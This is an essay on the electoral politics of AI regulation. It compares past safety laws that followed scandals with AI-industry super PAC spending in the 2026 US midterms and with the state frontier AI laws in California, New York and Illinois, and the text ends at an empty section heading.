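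Scandals had less effect where people had already taken sides. When Culpepper and Lee told people that Exxon's own scientists had predicted global warming in the 1970s, British, French and German respondents and American Democrats wanted more climate regulation, but American Republicans did not. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, voters in both parties agreed that its founder was guilty of fraud, but left-leaning media blamed weak regulation and right-leaning media blamed his morals. The cryptocurrency industry later spent heavily in the 2024 elections. Opinion on AI is still less divided, since majorities in both parties want rules, but the widening gap between liberals and conservatives over its dangers suggests that this may not last.

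### The US drug law that began with prices

In late 1959 Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, opened hearings on the price of medicines. According to Higby (2017), in *Remembering Pharmacy's Past*, he was suspicious because the leading broad-spectrum antibiotics had all cost exactly the same for a decade, and American companies sold their drugs more cheaply in Europe and Canada than at home.

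Kefauver proposed more competition as the remedy. His 1961 bill would have required companies to show that a modified drug was significantly better than the original to get a new patent, and would have let anyone make a patented drug after three years by paying royalties, according to Kaiser Health News' *Talk about déjà vu*. It would also have let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judge drugs' effectiveness as well as their safety. The industry responded with a publicity campaign to portray prescriptions as a bargain, and the bill never reached a vote on the Senate floor.

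Wilbur Cohen, who managed health legislation for the Kennedy administration, told an interviewer for the National Library of Medicine (1974) that education and health insurance for the elderly took up nearly all of the staff's time. He called the bill's patent provisions "problem number 37". In this case, popular everyday causes did crowd out a drug bill. By April 1962 Kennedy was backing the bill, and he promised "better, safer and less expensive medicines" in his *Letter to Senator Eastland on Pending Legislation Relating to Drug Marketing* (1962). Two months later, administration officials and the drug industry produced a substitute with no patent provisions, as the historians Jeremy Greene and Scott Podolsky recount in an article reposted by Pharmaceutical Intelligence.

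Then the American press took up the story of thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad had prescribed for morning sickness and that had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it for sale in the United States, but the company seeking approval had already given it to 1,200 doctors, and the FDA linked it to 17 affected American births. With the November 1962 elections weeks away, both chambers of Congress passed the drug bill unanimously, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. The newspaper headline *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill* also reported the defeat of Senator Kefauver's plan to lower drug prices.

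Kefauver's interest in drug prices had led to the hearings, the evidence and a draft law, but the bill stalled until the thalidomide disaster brought it enough votes. The law's most important new rule required companies to prove that a drug worked. That rule was already in the stalled bill and had little to do with thalidomide, which was dangerous rather than ineffective and which the FDA had kept off the market under the old rules. Time (1962) reported that the bill had changed so often that few doctors or patients could tell what was in it.

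The safety rules are still in force more than sixty years later, though critics think they were a hasty mistake. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the law "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and points out that thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice, the animals that laboratories use most. DeLong, drawing on Wilson, notes that FDA officials came to define catastrophe as approving another thalidomide, and worried less about patients who died waiting for a good drug. The price provisions never came back in that form, and nearly sixty years after Kefauver's hearings, senators were preparing to ask drug companies the same questions.

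### Germany's exit from nuclear power

Germany first decided to give up nuclear power in 2002, in a law passed by a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens. In autumn 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's center-right government extended the reactors' operating lives by an average of 12 years, partly to keep electricity affordable. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Merkel suspended the extension three days later and then had the oldest reactors taken offline.

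Baden-Württemberg, a southern state with four reactors, voted on 27 March. Merkel's Christian Democrats had governed it since 1953. According to leaked minutes, the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, had told industry executives that the coming state elections explained the sudden change of policy. The industry association said the minutes were wrong. If the change was meant to keep the state in Christian Democratic hands, it failed. The Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24% and formed a government with the Social Democrats. On 30 June the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022, roughly the timetable Merkel had abandoned nine months earlier.

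The Fukushima accident drew voters' attention to nuclear power without making German reactors any more dangerous. Germany had a party that had opposed nuclear power for thirty years and stood to gain from this attention. Britain and France, which had no comparable party with a chance of winning, kept their nuclear programs. Merkel turned against nuclear power partly because an election was approaching, but her party lost it anyway, probably because few people believed she had changed her mind.

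In 2010, electricity prices were an argument for keeping the reactors, but they made almost no difference in 2011. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022 and energy bills soared, the government let the last three reactors run for an extra three and a half months, until April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution, because fossil fuels replaced much of the lost power. A law that voters demand after a frightening accident can reduce one danger while increasing another that they notice less.

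### Genetically modified crops in Europe and America

The European Union regulated genetically modified (GM) crops strictly and the United States regulated them lightly, although neither had evidence that approved crops made anyone ill. US officials decided in 1986 to regulate the crops under existing laws, and in 1992 the FDA concluded that most GM foods needed no special approval.

The first large shipments of American GM soybeans reached Europe in late 1996. Earlier that year, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with mad cow disease (BSE). The scare left many Europeans unwilling to believe officials about food, although it had nothing to do with genetic modification. By 1998 Green parties were in government in France, Germany and Italy. In June 1999, shortly after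 the Greens gained seats in the European Parliament elections, five governments announced that they would block new GM approvals. The EU granted none between late 1998 and 2004, and then required labels and case-by-case safety assessments. Since 2015 member states have been free to ban cultivation, and more than half have done so in all or part of their territory. In December 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of these rules.

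Among these cases, Europe's rules on genetically modified crops are the best evidence that elected governments can act on a feared harm before it happens. But European governments risked little by acting, because most of the seed companies were American, few European jobs depended on them, and shoppers saw no benefit from the crops. American farmers, by contrast, found the crops easier to weed and protect from insects, so they had a financial stake in selling them.

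In September 2012, about 60% of Californians supported a ballot measure that would have required food companies to label genetically modified ingredients. Opponents, led by seed and food companies, outspent supporters by about five to one and warned that the measure would add hundreds of dollars a year to a family's grocery bill. The measure failed with 48.6% of the vote. A labeling requirement is milder than a safety rule, but the campaign is an example of how a cost-of-living argument can defeat a popular measure.

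Vermont passed its own law requiring labels on genetically modified food in 2014. It took effect in July 2016, and later that month Congress overrode it with a weaker national rule that lets companies put some of the information behind a code that shoppers scan with their phones. AI companies now want the same kind of federal pre-emption. Polls at the time found that around nine in ten Americans supported labels, but hardly any were likely to base their vote on the issue.

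### Banking after 2008

The 2008 financial crisis is the one case in which the danger was also an everyday economic concern, because reckless lending cost people their jobs and houses. Even so, Congress took almost two years to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, and Senate Republicans were still filibustering the bill in April 2010.

Senator Carl Levin, a Democrat who chaired an investigations subcommittee, had subpoenaed emails from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Culpepper told Grossmann that the bank supplied two million of them, expecting nobody to read them all. Levin's staff found employees using an obscenity to describe an investment they were selling to clients, and Levin read it out repeatedly at a televised hearing. Republican opposition to letting the bill go forward collapsed within days. In Culpepper's account, the senators gave way because they didn't want to defend Goldman Sachs on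 television, not because they had changed their minds. In July, President Barack Obama signed the bill, which included tighter limits on banks' trading with their own money.

Voters did little to reward the sponsors of Dodd-Frank. Four months after it became law, with unemployment above 9%, Democrats lost 63 House seats. Healy and Malhotra's finding about flood prevention seems to apply here too, since voters cared less about a future banking crisis that the law might prevent than about the lack of jobs.

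In 2018, after public attention had moved on, Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Sixteen Senate Democrats voted for the change. Some of them, such as Heidi Heitkamp of North Dakota and Jon Tester of Montana, faced re-election that autumn in states that Donald Trump had won, where local banks were popular and well connected. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, was one of the beneficiaries. Culpepper expects any law that follows a scandal to be weakened in this way, because companies keep lobbying after the public has stopped watching. Most of the 2010 rules still apply to the largest banks.

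### Social media after 2016

Russian interference in the 2016 US election, much of it through social media, started a long argument about regulating the platforms. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Congress called Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to testify, but failed to agree on a law.

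Voters in both parties distrusted the platforms, but for opposite reasons. Many Democrats wanted companies to remove more false and hateful posts, and many Republicans thought they already removed too much. Quirk says Wilson's scheme leaves out this kind of division. Where the parties agreed, other obstacles stopped legislation. A privacy bill passed a House committee by 53 to 2 in 2022 and then stalled, largely because Californians objected that it would override their state's stronger law. The Senate passed a children's online safety bill by 91 to 3 in 2024, and the House never voted on it. Neither failure clearly hurt members of Congress in elections.

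Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had collected signatures for a privacy ballot measure in California when the Cambridge Analytica story broke. Legislators expected the measure to pass, and they hurried through their own privacy law because they could amend it later. Technology companies immediately began weakening that law. In 2020 Mactaggart went back to voters with a second measure, which the legislature could strengthen but not weaken, and it won 56% of the vote. According to Culpepper, Amazon then wrote a milder privacy bill that Virginia adopted, part of an effort by technology companies to stop California's version from becoming the national standard. About 20 states now have privacy laws of varying strength.

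Europe was further ahead on privacy law partly by luck. When Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how closely US technology companies had worked with American and British intelligence agencies, the European Parliament was already amending a privacy bill that lobbyists had been filling with exceptions. The public reaction helped turn it into one of the strictest in the world. The Obama administration, whose own intelligence agency the leaks had embarrassed, didn't produce a bill until much later and consulted the companies so thoroughly that neither side wanted the result. The scandal helped most where a serious bill was already under discussion. After the 2026 midterms, the technology journalist Casey Newton warned that Congress could fail on AI as it had on social media, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

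### Whether everyday concerns carried or displaced the safety laws

| Case | Trigger | Electoral pressure | Law and what became of it | Part played by household finances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines | Thalidomide, 1962 | Congressional elections weeks away | Proof of safety and effectiveness; still in force | Started the bill, then lost its own provisions |
| German nuclear power | Fukushima, 2011 | State election and the rise of the Greens | Closure of all reactors, completed in 2023 | Opposed the law, and delayed the last closures by months |
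| GM crops, EU | Beef scare and soybean imports, 1996 | Green ministers and wary shoppers | Approvals frozen until 2004; strict rules since, now loosening | Little |
| GM crops, US | None | Weak, despite support for labels | No special safety law; weak national labels since 2016 | Farm incomes favored the crops, and grocery prices helped defeat labels |
| US banking | Crisis of 2008 | Anger at banks before the 2010 midterms | Dodd-Frank Act; partly rolled back in 2018 | The danger itself was economic |
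| US social media | Election interference and Cambridge Analytica | Broad but split by party | No comprehensive federal law; stronger rules in California and the EU | Little, since most services are free |

Kefauver's bill is the clearest example of a concern about prices leading to a safety law, though the result is discouraging for anyone whose original concern was prices. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a bill on data centers or children that gained rules for frontier AI after an accident. The reverse could also happen, with a frontier AI bill losing its safety provisions to win votes for its provisions on electricity. The industry will presumably fight hardest against whichever provisions cost it most. In 1962 those were the patent provisions, and Congress could drop them because no dramatic event had made high prices unbearable.

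Displacement happens mainly in quiet periods. Kennedy's staff had no time for drug patents before thalidomide, and a warning about grocery bills was enough to defeat a labeling measure that no disaster had prompted. In the weeks after a shock, worries about cost did almost nothing to stop laws. German politicians who had defended cheap nuclear electricity in 2010 voted to close the reactors in 2011.

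The failures had more to do with party division, disputes over pre-emption and the lack of a ready bill than with voters' concern about prices. That concern could still have crowded out safety proposals more often than these examples suggest, since a proposal that failed because everyone was thinking about inflation would have left few traces and given historians little reason to write about it.

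### How far the parallels hold for AI

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Some find reason for hope in the late 1940s, when governments, shocked by the atomic bomb, briefly took seriously a plan to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The plan failed as the Cold War set in, and the works mostly treat it as a warning. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology because both can fail irreversibly, but stresses that AI spreads much faster, since copying a model requires no rare materials.

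Critics think AI differs too much from nuclear technology for the comparison to be useful. Hatz lists their objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where a policy wouldn't transfer, because we can learn from finding out why.

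The objection about AI's many uses is the most serious one for electoral politics. Few Americans had ever taken thalidomide, and Germans could get their electricity from other sources. But more than a billion people now use AI, many of them at work. They would notice the same day if a rule took away a model they relied on, whereas the drug law caused no such immediate loss. Rules that apply only before a company releases a new model avoid much of this problem, because people don't miss a product they have never had.

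The five cases are also famous, and choosing famous cases makes disasters seem more likely to lead to laws than they are. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, makes the related point that histories of medicine built around a single terrible drug can miss the slower institutional changes behind it. Fukushima mattered so much in Germany partly because of three decades of anti-nuclear organizing, which a study that began with the accident would leave out.

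A harder problem is that most of these laws followed visible harm. In the two most successful cases, the victims were mostly in other countries, so American and German politicians could learn from a disaster without their own countries suffering the worst of it. The harm from a runaway AI system or an engineered pandemic might not stay abroad. Waiting for a disaster is a reasonable way to regulate oil tankers, because each spill is a separate and limited accident. But if the first AI catastrophe killed millions of people or left humans unable to control the system that caused it, a strict law afterward would be little use.

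Smaller accidents could give an earlier warning if people recognize them. The Chinese hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was a real misuse of a frontier model, but it left no photographs of victims and had little visible effect on voters a year later. Culpepper predicts a big AI scandal followed by strong regulation, and thinks a failure of AI safety or a financial crash is at least as likely to cause the scandal as job losses are. After a crash that bankrupted AI companies, legislators would be more likely to write rules to protect investors than rules against bioweapons, unless a bill on frontier AI was already waiting, as Kefauver's drug bill was.

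## Campaign money from the AI industry and its critics

AI executives and investors also tried to influence who would write the rules. Groups funded by AI money spent $79 million on 68 races for Congress in 2026, and most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. This is weak evidence that voters punished candidates for AI-funded support, because Republicans of every kind lost on election night. The money probably did less to hold back regulation of frontier AI than its size suggests, since one of the two main networks promoted candidates who wanted stricter rules.

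### How a single-industry super PAC works

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The 2010 court case *SpeechNow* created this kind of committee, according to the LPE Project. Super PACs mostly buy advertisements.

A super PAC that represents one industry can influence Congress without majority support, as long as enough members would rather not offend it. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes the usual strategy. The group spends modestly on safe incumbents and on both sides of close races, then spends enormous sums against a few prominent opponents. The advertisements don't have to mention the industry.

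A calculation with invented numbers shows how a few attacks can be enough to deter many legislators. In the earlier illustration, supporting an AI safety rule gained a candidate as little as 0.2 points. Suppose the same candidate would lose 3 points if targeted by a hostile advertising campaign. A legislator who cares only about re-election should then drop the rule if the chance of being attacked is above 0.2 ÷ 3, or about one in fifteen. No super PAC can afford to attack one in fifteen of the 535 members of Congress on that scale, but legislators act on their own estimate of the risk, and a famous defeat raises that estimate.

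### Fairshake's 2024 campaign

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, showed in 2024 how an industry can spend to defeat some candidates and support others. The Intercept (2024) reported that the PAC had raised more than $200 million by that October. In California's Senate primary that March, it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic representative, who lost. Bloomberg's *Crypto Titans Threaten to Unleash War Chest on Hostile Lawmakers* (2024) reported that the industry then cited her defeat as a warning to other candidates. In Ohio, Fairshake spent more than $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and often criticized crypto. The Washington Examiner's *Campaign cash buys Big Crypto allies on Capitol Hill* reports that the PAC also spent $10 million on each of two Democrats, Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, who both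 won.

According to Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024), a former employee of the crypto exchange Coinbase said the point of the industry's campaign spending was to hit politicians "where they are most sensitive—reelection", not to explain cryptocurrency to voters.

Fairshake may have had less effect on the results than it claimed. Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points in 2024 and Sherrod Brown lost by less than 4, so Brown might well have lost even if the crypto industry had spent nothing. According to Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, AIPAC, the main pro-Israel lobby, also spent money in all 29 races that Fairshake's central super PAC entered. Some of the victories that made Fairshake look powerful could just as easily be credited to AIPAC.

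Congress became friendlier to crypto. Ferguson et al. studied votes on the GENIUS Act, a crypto bill, and found that each extra $1,000 a legislator received from crypto interests was associated with 0.2% higher odds of voting yes, which compounds to about 22% higher odds for $100,000. But donors prefer legislators who already agree with them, so some of this link would exist even if the money had changed nobody's vote.

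### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, copied Fairshake's model. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Andreessen Horowitz and its executives also fund Fairshake, according to Americans for Financial Reform.

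Leading the Future says it supports regulation, provided Congress writes it. In practice, it wants light national rules that override state laws, including those on frontier AI. It runs two super PACs, Think Big to support Democrats and American Mission to support Republicans.

Public First formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It wants stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. The network's central nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

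Anthropic couldn't have given half of that, because it had donated only $20 million by then. It gave another $20 million in July and stated that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic hadn't clearly stated this restriction publicly when it made the first donation in February, and most news coverage assumed that the money would pay for campaign ads. *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, published by the AI news site Transformer, reports that Anthropic disclosed the restriction after reporters asked whether the donation complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. Transformer argued that the misunderstanding had helped Public First, because politicians thought it had more money for elections than it did.

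A gift restricted to public education can still help a nonprofit spend more on elections. Politics can't be the main activity of a nonprofit like Public First Action, which usually means it must spend less than half its money on elections. Each dollar of Anthropic's money that it spends on public education therefore lets it spend almost a dollar of other donors' money on elections. The line between education and campaigning is also blurry. Transformer describes an advertisement that praised Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, and asked voters to urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". It may count as education because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote.

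Leading the Future still had far more cash for campaigning at the end of June. It held $31.5 million after passing $20 million to its two affiliates, while Public First's three super PACs held about $2.1 million combined, according to filings reported in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First, a nonprofit, had just put nearly $10 million into one of its super PACs for a single Democratic primary in New York.

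### The primary in New York's 12th district

According to the analysis of election filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores. Bores, a state assembly member and lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, was running for an open and heavily Democratic House seat in Manhattan.

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025. An attack like this deters other politicians only if they don't want to be in the target's position, but the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, immediately congratulated Bores and said the attacks bolstered his reputation as a "safety champion".

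According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Together these figures slightly exceed Sledge's total, but by either account more AI money supported Bores than opposed him. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*.

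Bores lost on 23 June, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another assembly member. Leading the Future had helped defeat Bores, who wrote a frontier AI law, but Lasher co-sponsored the same law and supports a data-center moratorium. The district will therefore probably still elect a representative who would vote for frontier AI regulation.

*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that television and digital ads from the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, largely avoided AI across nearly 50 races. The Nation (2026) had noticed the same thing about the AI lobby's ads in March. Leading the Future had an obvious reason to avoid the subject, since few voters want lighter regulation, but Public First's ads mostly left AI out too, even though its position is popular. Campaign professionals on both sides most likely thought other subjects moved more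 votes, which would fit the low salience of AI in polls. A candidate who wins this way owes donors a favor without having promised voters anything about AI.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future entered the race, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. After Bores lost, Leading the Future co-founder Josh Vlasto said the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Bores later told Sledge that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

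Calvin's account is plausible, but it leaves out Public First's $15 million. A candidate who starts out polling in single digits can rise a long way on that much advertising, even without a backlash.

### The retreat before November

By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Based on Sledge's figures, the total was roughly $60 million, so contested races had received about $3 million, a seventh of what the networks had spent on Bores. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections by 26 October and had $34 million left when it last reported its accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

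Sledge reports that campaign finance experts and industry observers saw this as a response to public anger. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, said the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data-center buildout. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Industry groups have other reasons to avoid close general elections, though. Primaries attract fewer voters, and in a safe district the primary decides who goes to Congress. Leading the Future had followed this logic since the spring, when it pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans in contested primaries for reliably Republican seats, two of whom already had Trump's endorsement, according to Fox News. An industry that needs votes from both parties also antagonizes one party when it helps the other in a close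 race. By October, Democrats looked likely to win at least one chamber, so an industry group had good reason not to spend against them.

The group did not become more open as it pulled back. Bot Mutiny reports that the group routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says violates disclosure rules.

### What the money bought in November

Leading the Future spent heavily on one competitive general election, South Carolina's Senate race, and its candidate lost. Its affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, according to Stan, while *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives nearly $4.1 million, including spending on a primary runoff. The winner, Democrat Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline."

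White's race-by-race account also covers smaller AI spenders, among them Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group.

| Race | AI money | Candidate it supported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1–4.8 million | Darline Graham, Republican | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | Laurie Buckhout, Republican | Lost |
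| Alabama 2nd | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | Rhett Marques, Republican | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 in the primary | Pete Ricketts, Republican | Won |
| Colorado 8th | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Manny Rutinel, Democrat | Won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | Mike Rogers, Republican | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Susan Collins, Republican | Lost |
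| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | Ashley Hinson, Republican | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $81,000 | Roger Marshall, Republican | Lost |

Party predicts the results in this list much better than views on AI do. Seven of the eight Republicans lost, including one whom Public First had supported, and the only Democrat won. Public First nonetheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

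The AI networks spent $79 million in total, more than a quarter of it on Bores. Leading the Future ended the year with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one it ran against him.

### Whether the money backfired

Many commentators concluded that industry money works while an issue is obscure but backfires once voters notice it. The left-wing magazine *In These Times* ran a headline about the backfiring, *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*. The claim that money works on obscure issues fits Culpepper's idea of quiet politics.

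Voters' lack of attention to cryptocurrency was not enough to protect the industry's campaign money in 2026. The crypto super PAC Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general-election races, according to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. The industry spent $64 million in Ohio to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, far more than in 2024, but this time he won. Crypto was no more of an issue for most Ohioans than it had been two years earlier. The main change was that 2026 was a terrible year for Republicans, while 2024 had been a good one.

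Other big spenders also lost that night. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. South Carolina's result was not unusual either, since Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas and Iowa, where AI groups had spent very little.

Primaries are a better test of campaign spending because the national swing between the parties doesn't affect them. White calculates that $30.8 million (64%) of the $48.5 million that crypto super PACs spent in competitive primaries and runoffs went to the winning side. The money did much worse in Illinois in March, where AI and crypto groups together spent nearly $20 million on Democratic primaries and mostly lost, according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic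 primaries* (Brown, 2026). Neither industry's money reliably won primaries or hurt the candidates it backed. White noted at the time that the Illinois losers may simply have faced strong opponents.

Win rates can't settle the question. A Fairshake spokesman said that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White found that Fairshake had won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. With enough safe seats, a group can have a win rate above 90% while winning just over half of its competitive races. Safe seats also raise Leading the Future's win rate.

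There is stronger evidence of a backlash in donations and publicity than in votes. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time Bores lost, and its organizers credited anger at the attacks on candidates who favored regulation. In Utah, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican, to drop his AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his race for the state senate. His win shows that a candidate can defy the industry and still be elected, even in a Republican state, but it doesn't show that defying the industry won him votes.

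A group could also lose most of its races and still frighten legislators, which was the purpose of attacking Bores. It is hard to observe whether the attack did frighten them, because the effect would be bills that nobody introduced. Sherrod Brown's experience is mixed evidence on whether such threats work. Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) reports that he softened his position on crypto after losing in 2024, as the threat is supposed to make politicians do. The industry then spent even more against him. Politicians have less reason to give way if doing so won't spare them, and Brown's return to the Senate shows that an attack need not end a career.

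AI donors also face organized money on the other side, which crypto donors largely avoided. A legislator who sponsors a frontier AI bill can now hope that Public First will outspend the attackers, as it did in New York. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC supported by technology workers, went further than either large network by running ads about candidates' positions on AI. It spent $612,000 against Buckhout in North Carolina. Some Democratic groups ran similar ads against Republicans. If more campaigns focus on AI itself, the 2028 elections will be a better test of whether industry money backfires.

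### Britain and the European Union

A campaign like the one against Bores would be illegal in Britain. In a general election, an outside group can spend only £700 supporting or opposing a particular candidate, and the law bans paid political advertising on television and radio. Companies may donate to parties, but party spending is also limited.

EU countries mostly set their own election spending rules. France bans corporate donations to candidates and parties and caps campaign spending. Germany allows corporate donations, but its parties get a large share of their income from public funds. Meta and Google stopped carrying political ads across the EU in October 2025, when new rules on labeling and targeting took effect. An AI company would also gain little by defeating one member of the European Parliament, because the European Commission, which voters do not elect, drafts the laws. Companies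 that want to change AI rules in Brussels or London therefore rely mainly on lobbying, which voters rarely see.

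## Party competition in the United States

Neither American party has a settled position on AI. Democrats have passed all the binding frontier AI laws so far, in three states they control, after bargaining that few voters followed. They then won Congress in November 2026 with advertisements mostly about power bills and corruption. They can pass a frontier AI law in the House without Republican votes, but they need Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature, so a modest federal law is more likely than a strong one.

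### How the state laws passed

California's legislature passed the first frontier bill, SB 1047, by wide margins in August 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had written it. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. It would also have required developers to have a way to shut the model down and, later, to undergo yearly audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and eight of California's Democrats in the US House, including Zoe Lofgren and Scott Peters, asked Governor Newsom to veto it. Anthropic said after late amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

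Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, so a smaller but equally dangerous model could escape the rules. He then asked a group of academics to suggest something better. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. In June 2025 the group recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

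Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, along those lines. It had no shutdown rule and no ban on unreasonably risky releases, and he removed the audits late in the session. Anthropic endorsed the bill, the other large developers opposed it much less strongly, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

New York's RAISE Act lost many of the same parts. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offenses. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted something closer to California's law, and that December Transformer ran a headline that included the words "Hochul guts the RAISE Act." The version she and the legislature agreed on dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Hochul signed it days after Trump's order against state AI laws.

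Illinois became the third state to enact such a law, in July 2026. Its legislators could start from a text that the companies had already come to accept, and they restored the yearly audit that California had dropped.

Voters had little influence on what these laws contain. Californians' opinions can't have changed much between September 2024 and September 2025, yet Newsom rejected one bill and signed the other. The text and the companies' attitude to it had changed. Newsom couldn't run for governor again and suffered no visible political harm from the veto. Hochul faced an election in 2026 and still weakened a popular bill 11 months before it.

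Elections mattered mainly because they decided who governed. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all three states, and the White House had much less influence over them than over Republicans like Doug Fiefia in Utah. Public support also let legislators vote yes without fear of angering constituents.

That support may be starting to have more influence. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) reports that Hochul now wants to build on the RAISE Act and that California will soon certify independent evaluators who work with frontier developers. Hochul has presumably noticed how New Yorkers feel about data centers, but she could equally be reacting to the Illinois law or to the reduced risk that the new Congress will override New York's laws.

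### Neither party owns the issue

Issue ownership is voters' belief that one party handles an issue better than its rivals. The political scientist John Petrocik argued in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections* (1996) that candidates try to focus campaigns on issues their own party owns, because voters' beliefs about which party handles an issue better take years to change.

In July 2026, Pew asked 3,554 US adults which party they agreed with on policy in a dozen areas (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). On AI, 51% agreed with neither. The next highest figure for "neither" was 33%, on the budget deficit (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Republican Party advantage on immigration narrows*).

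| Poll in 2026 | Question about AI | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, the same or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, July | Which party do you agree with? | 22% | 23% | 51% neither |
| YouGov, June | Which party handles it better? | 17% | 17% | 32% the same, 34% not sure |
| Fox News, April | Which party would handle it better? | 51% | 46% | Few |

The Fox News result is within the margin of error. People seem to choose their usual party when a question offers few other answers, which makes the Pew and YouGov polls better guides to what they think about AI specifically. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an NBC News poll in March also found that voters trusted neither party to handle AI's problems.

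In one set of surveys from late in the campaign, however, voters in four swing districts trusted Democrats over Republicans by 7 to 10 points to hold AI executives accountable, according to *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026). Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that was about to run ads on the subject, paid for the surveys. The phrase "holding executives accountable" also favors Democrats more than "handling AI" does.

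### Divisions inside each party

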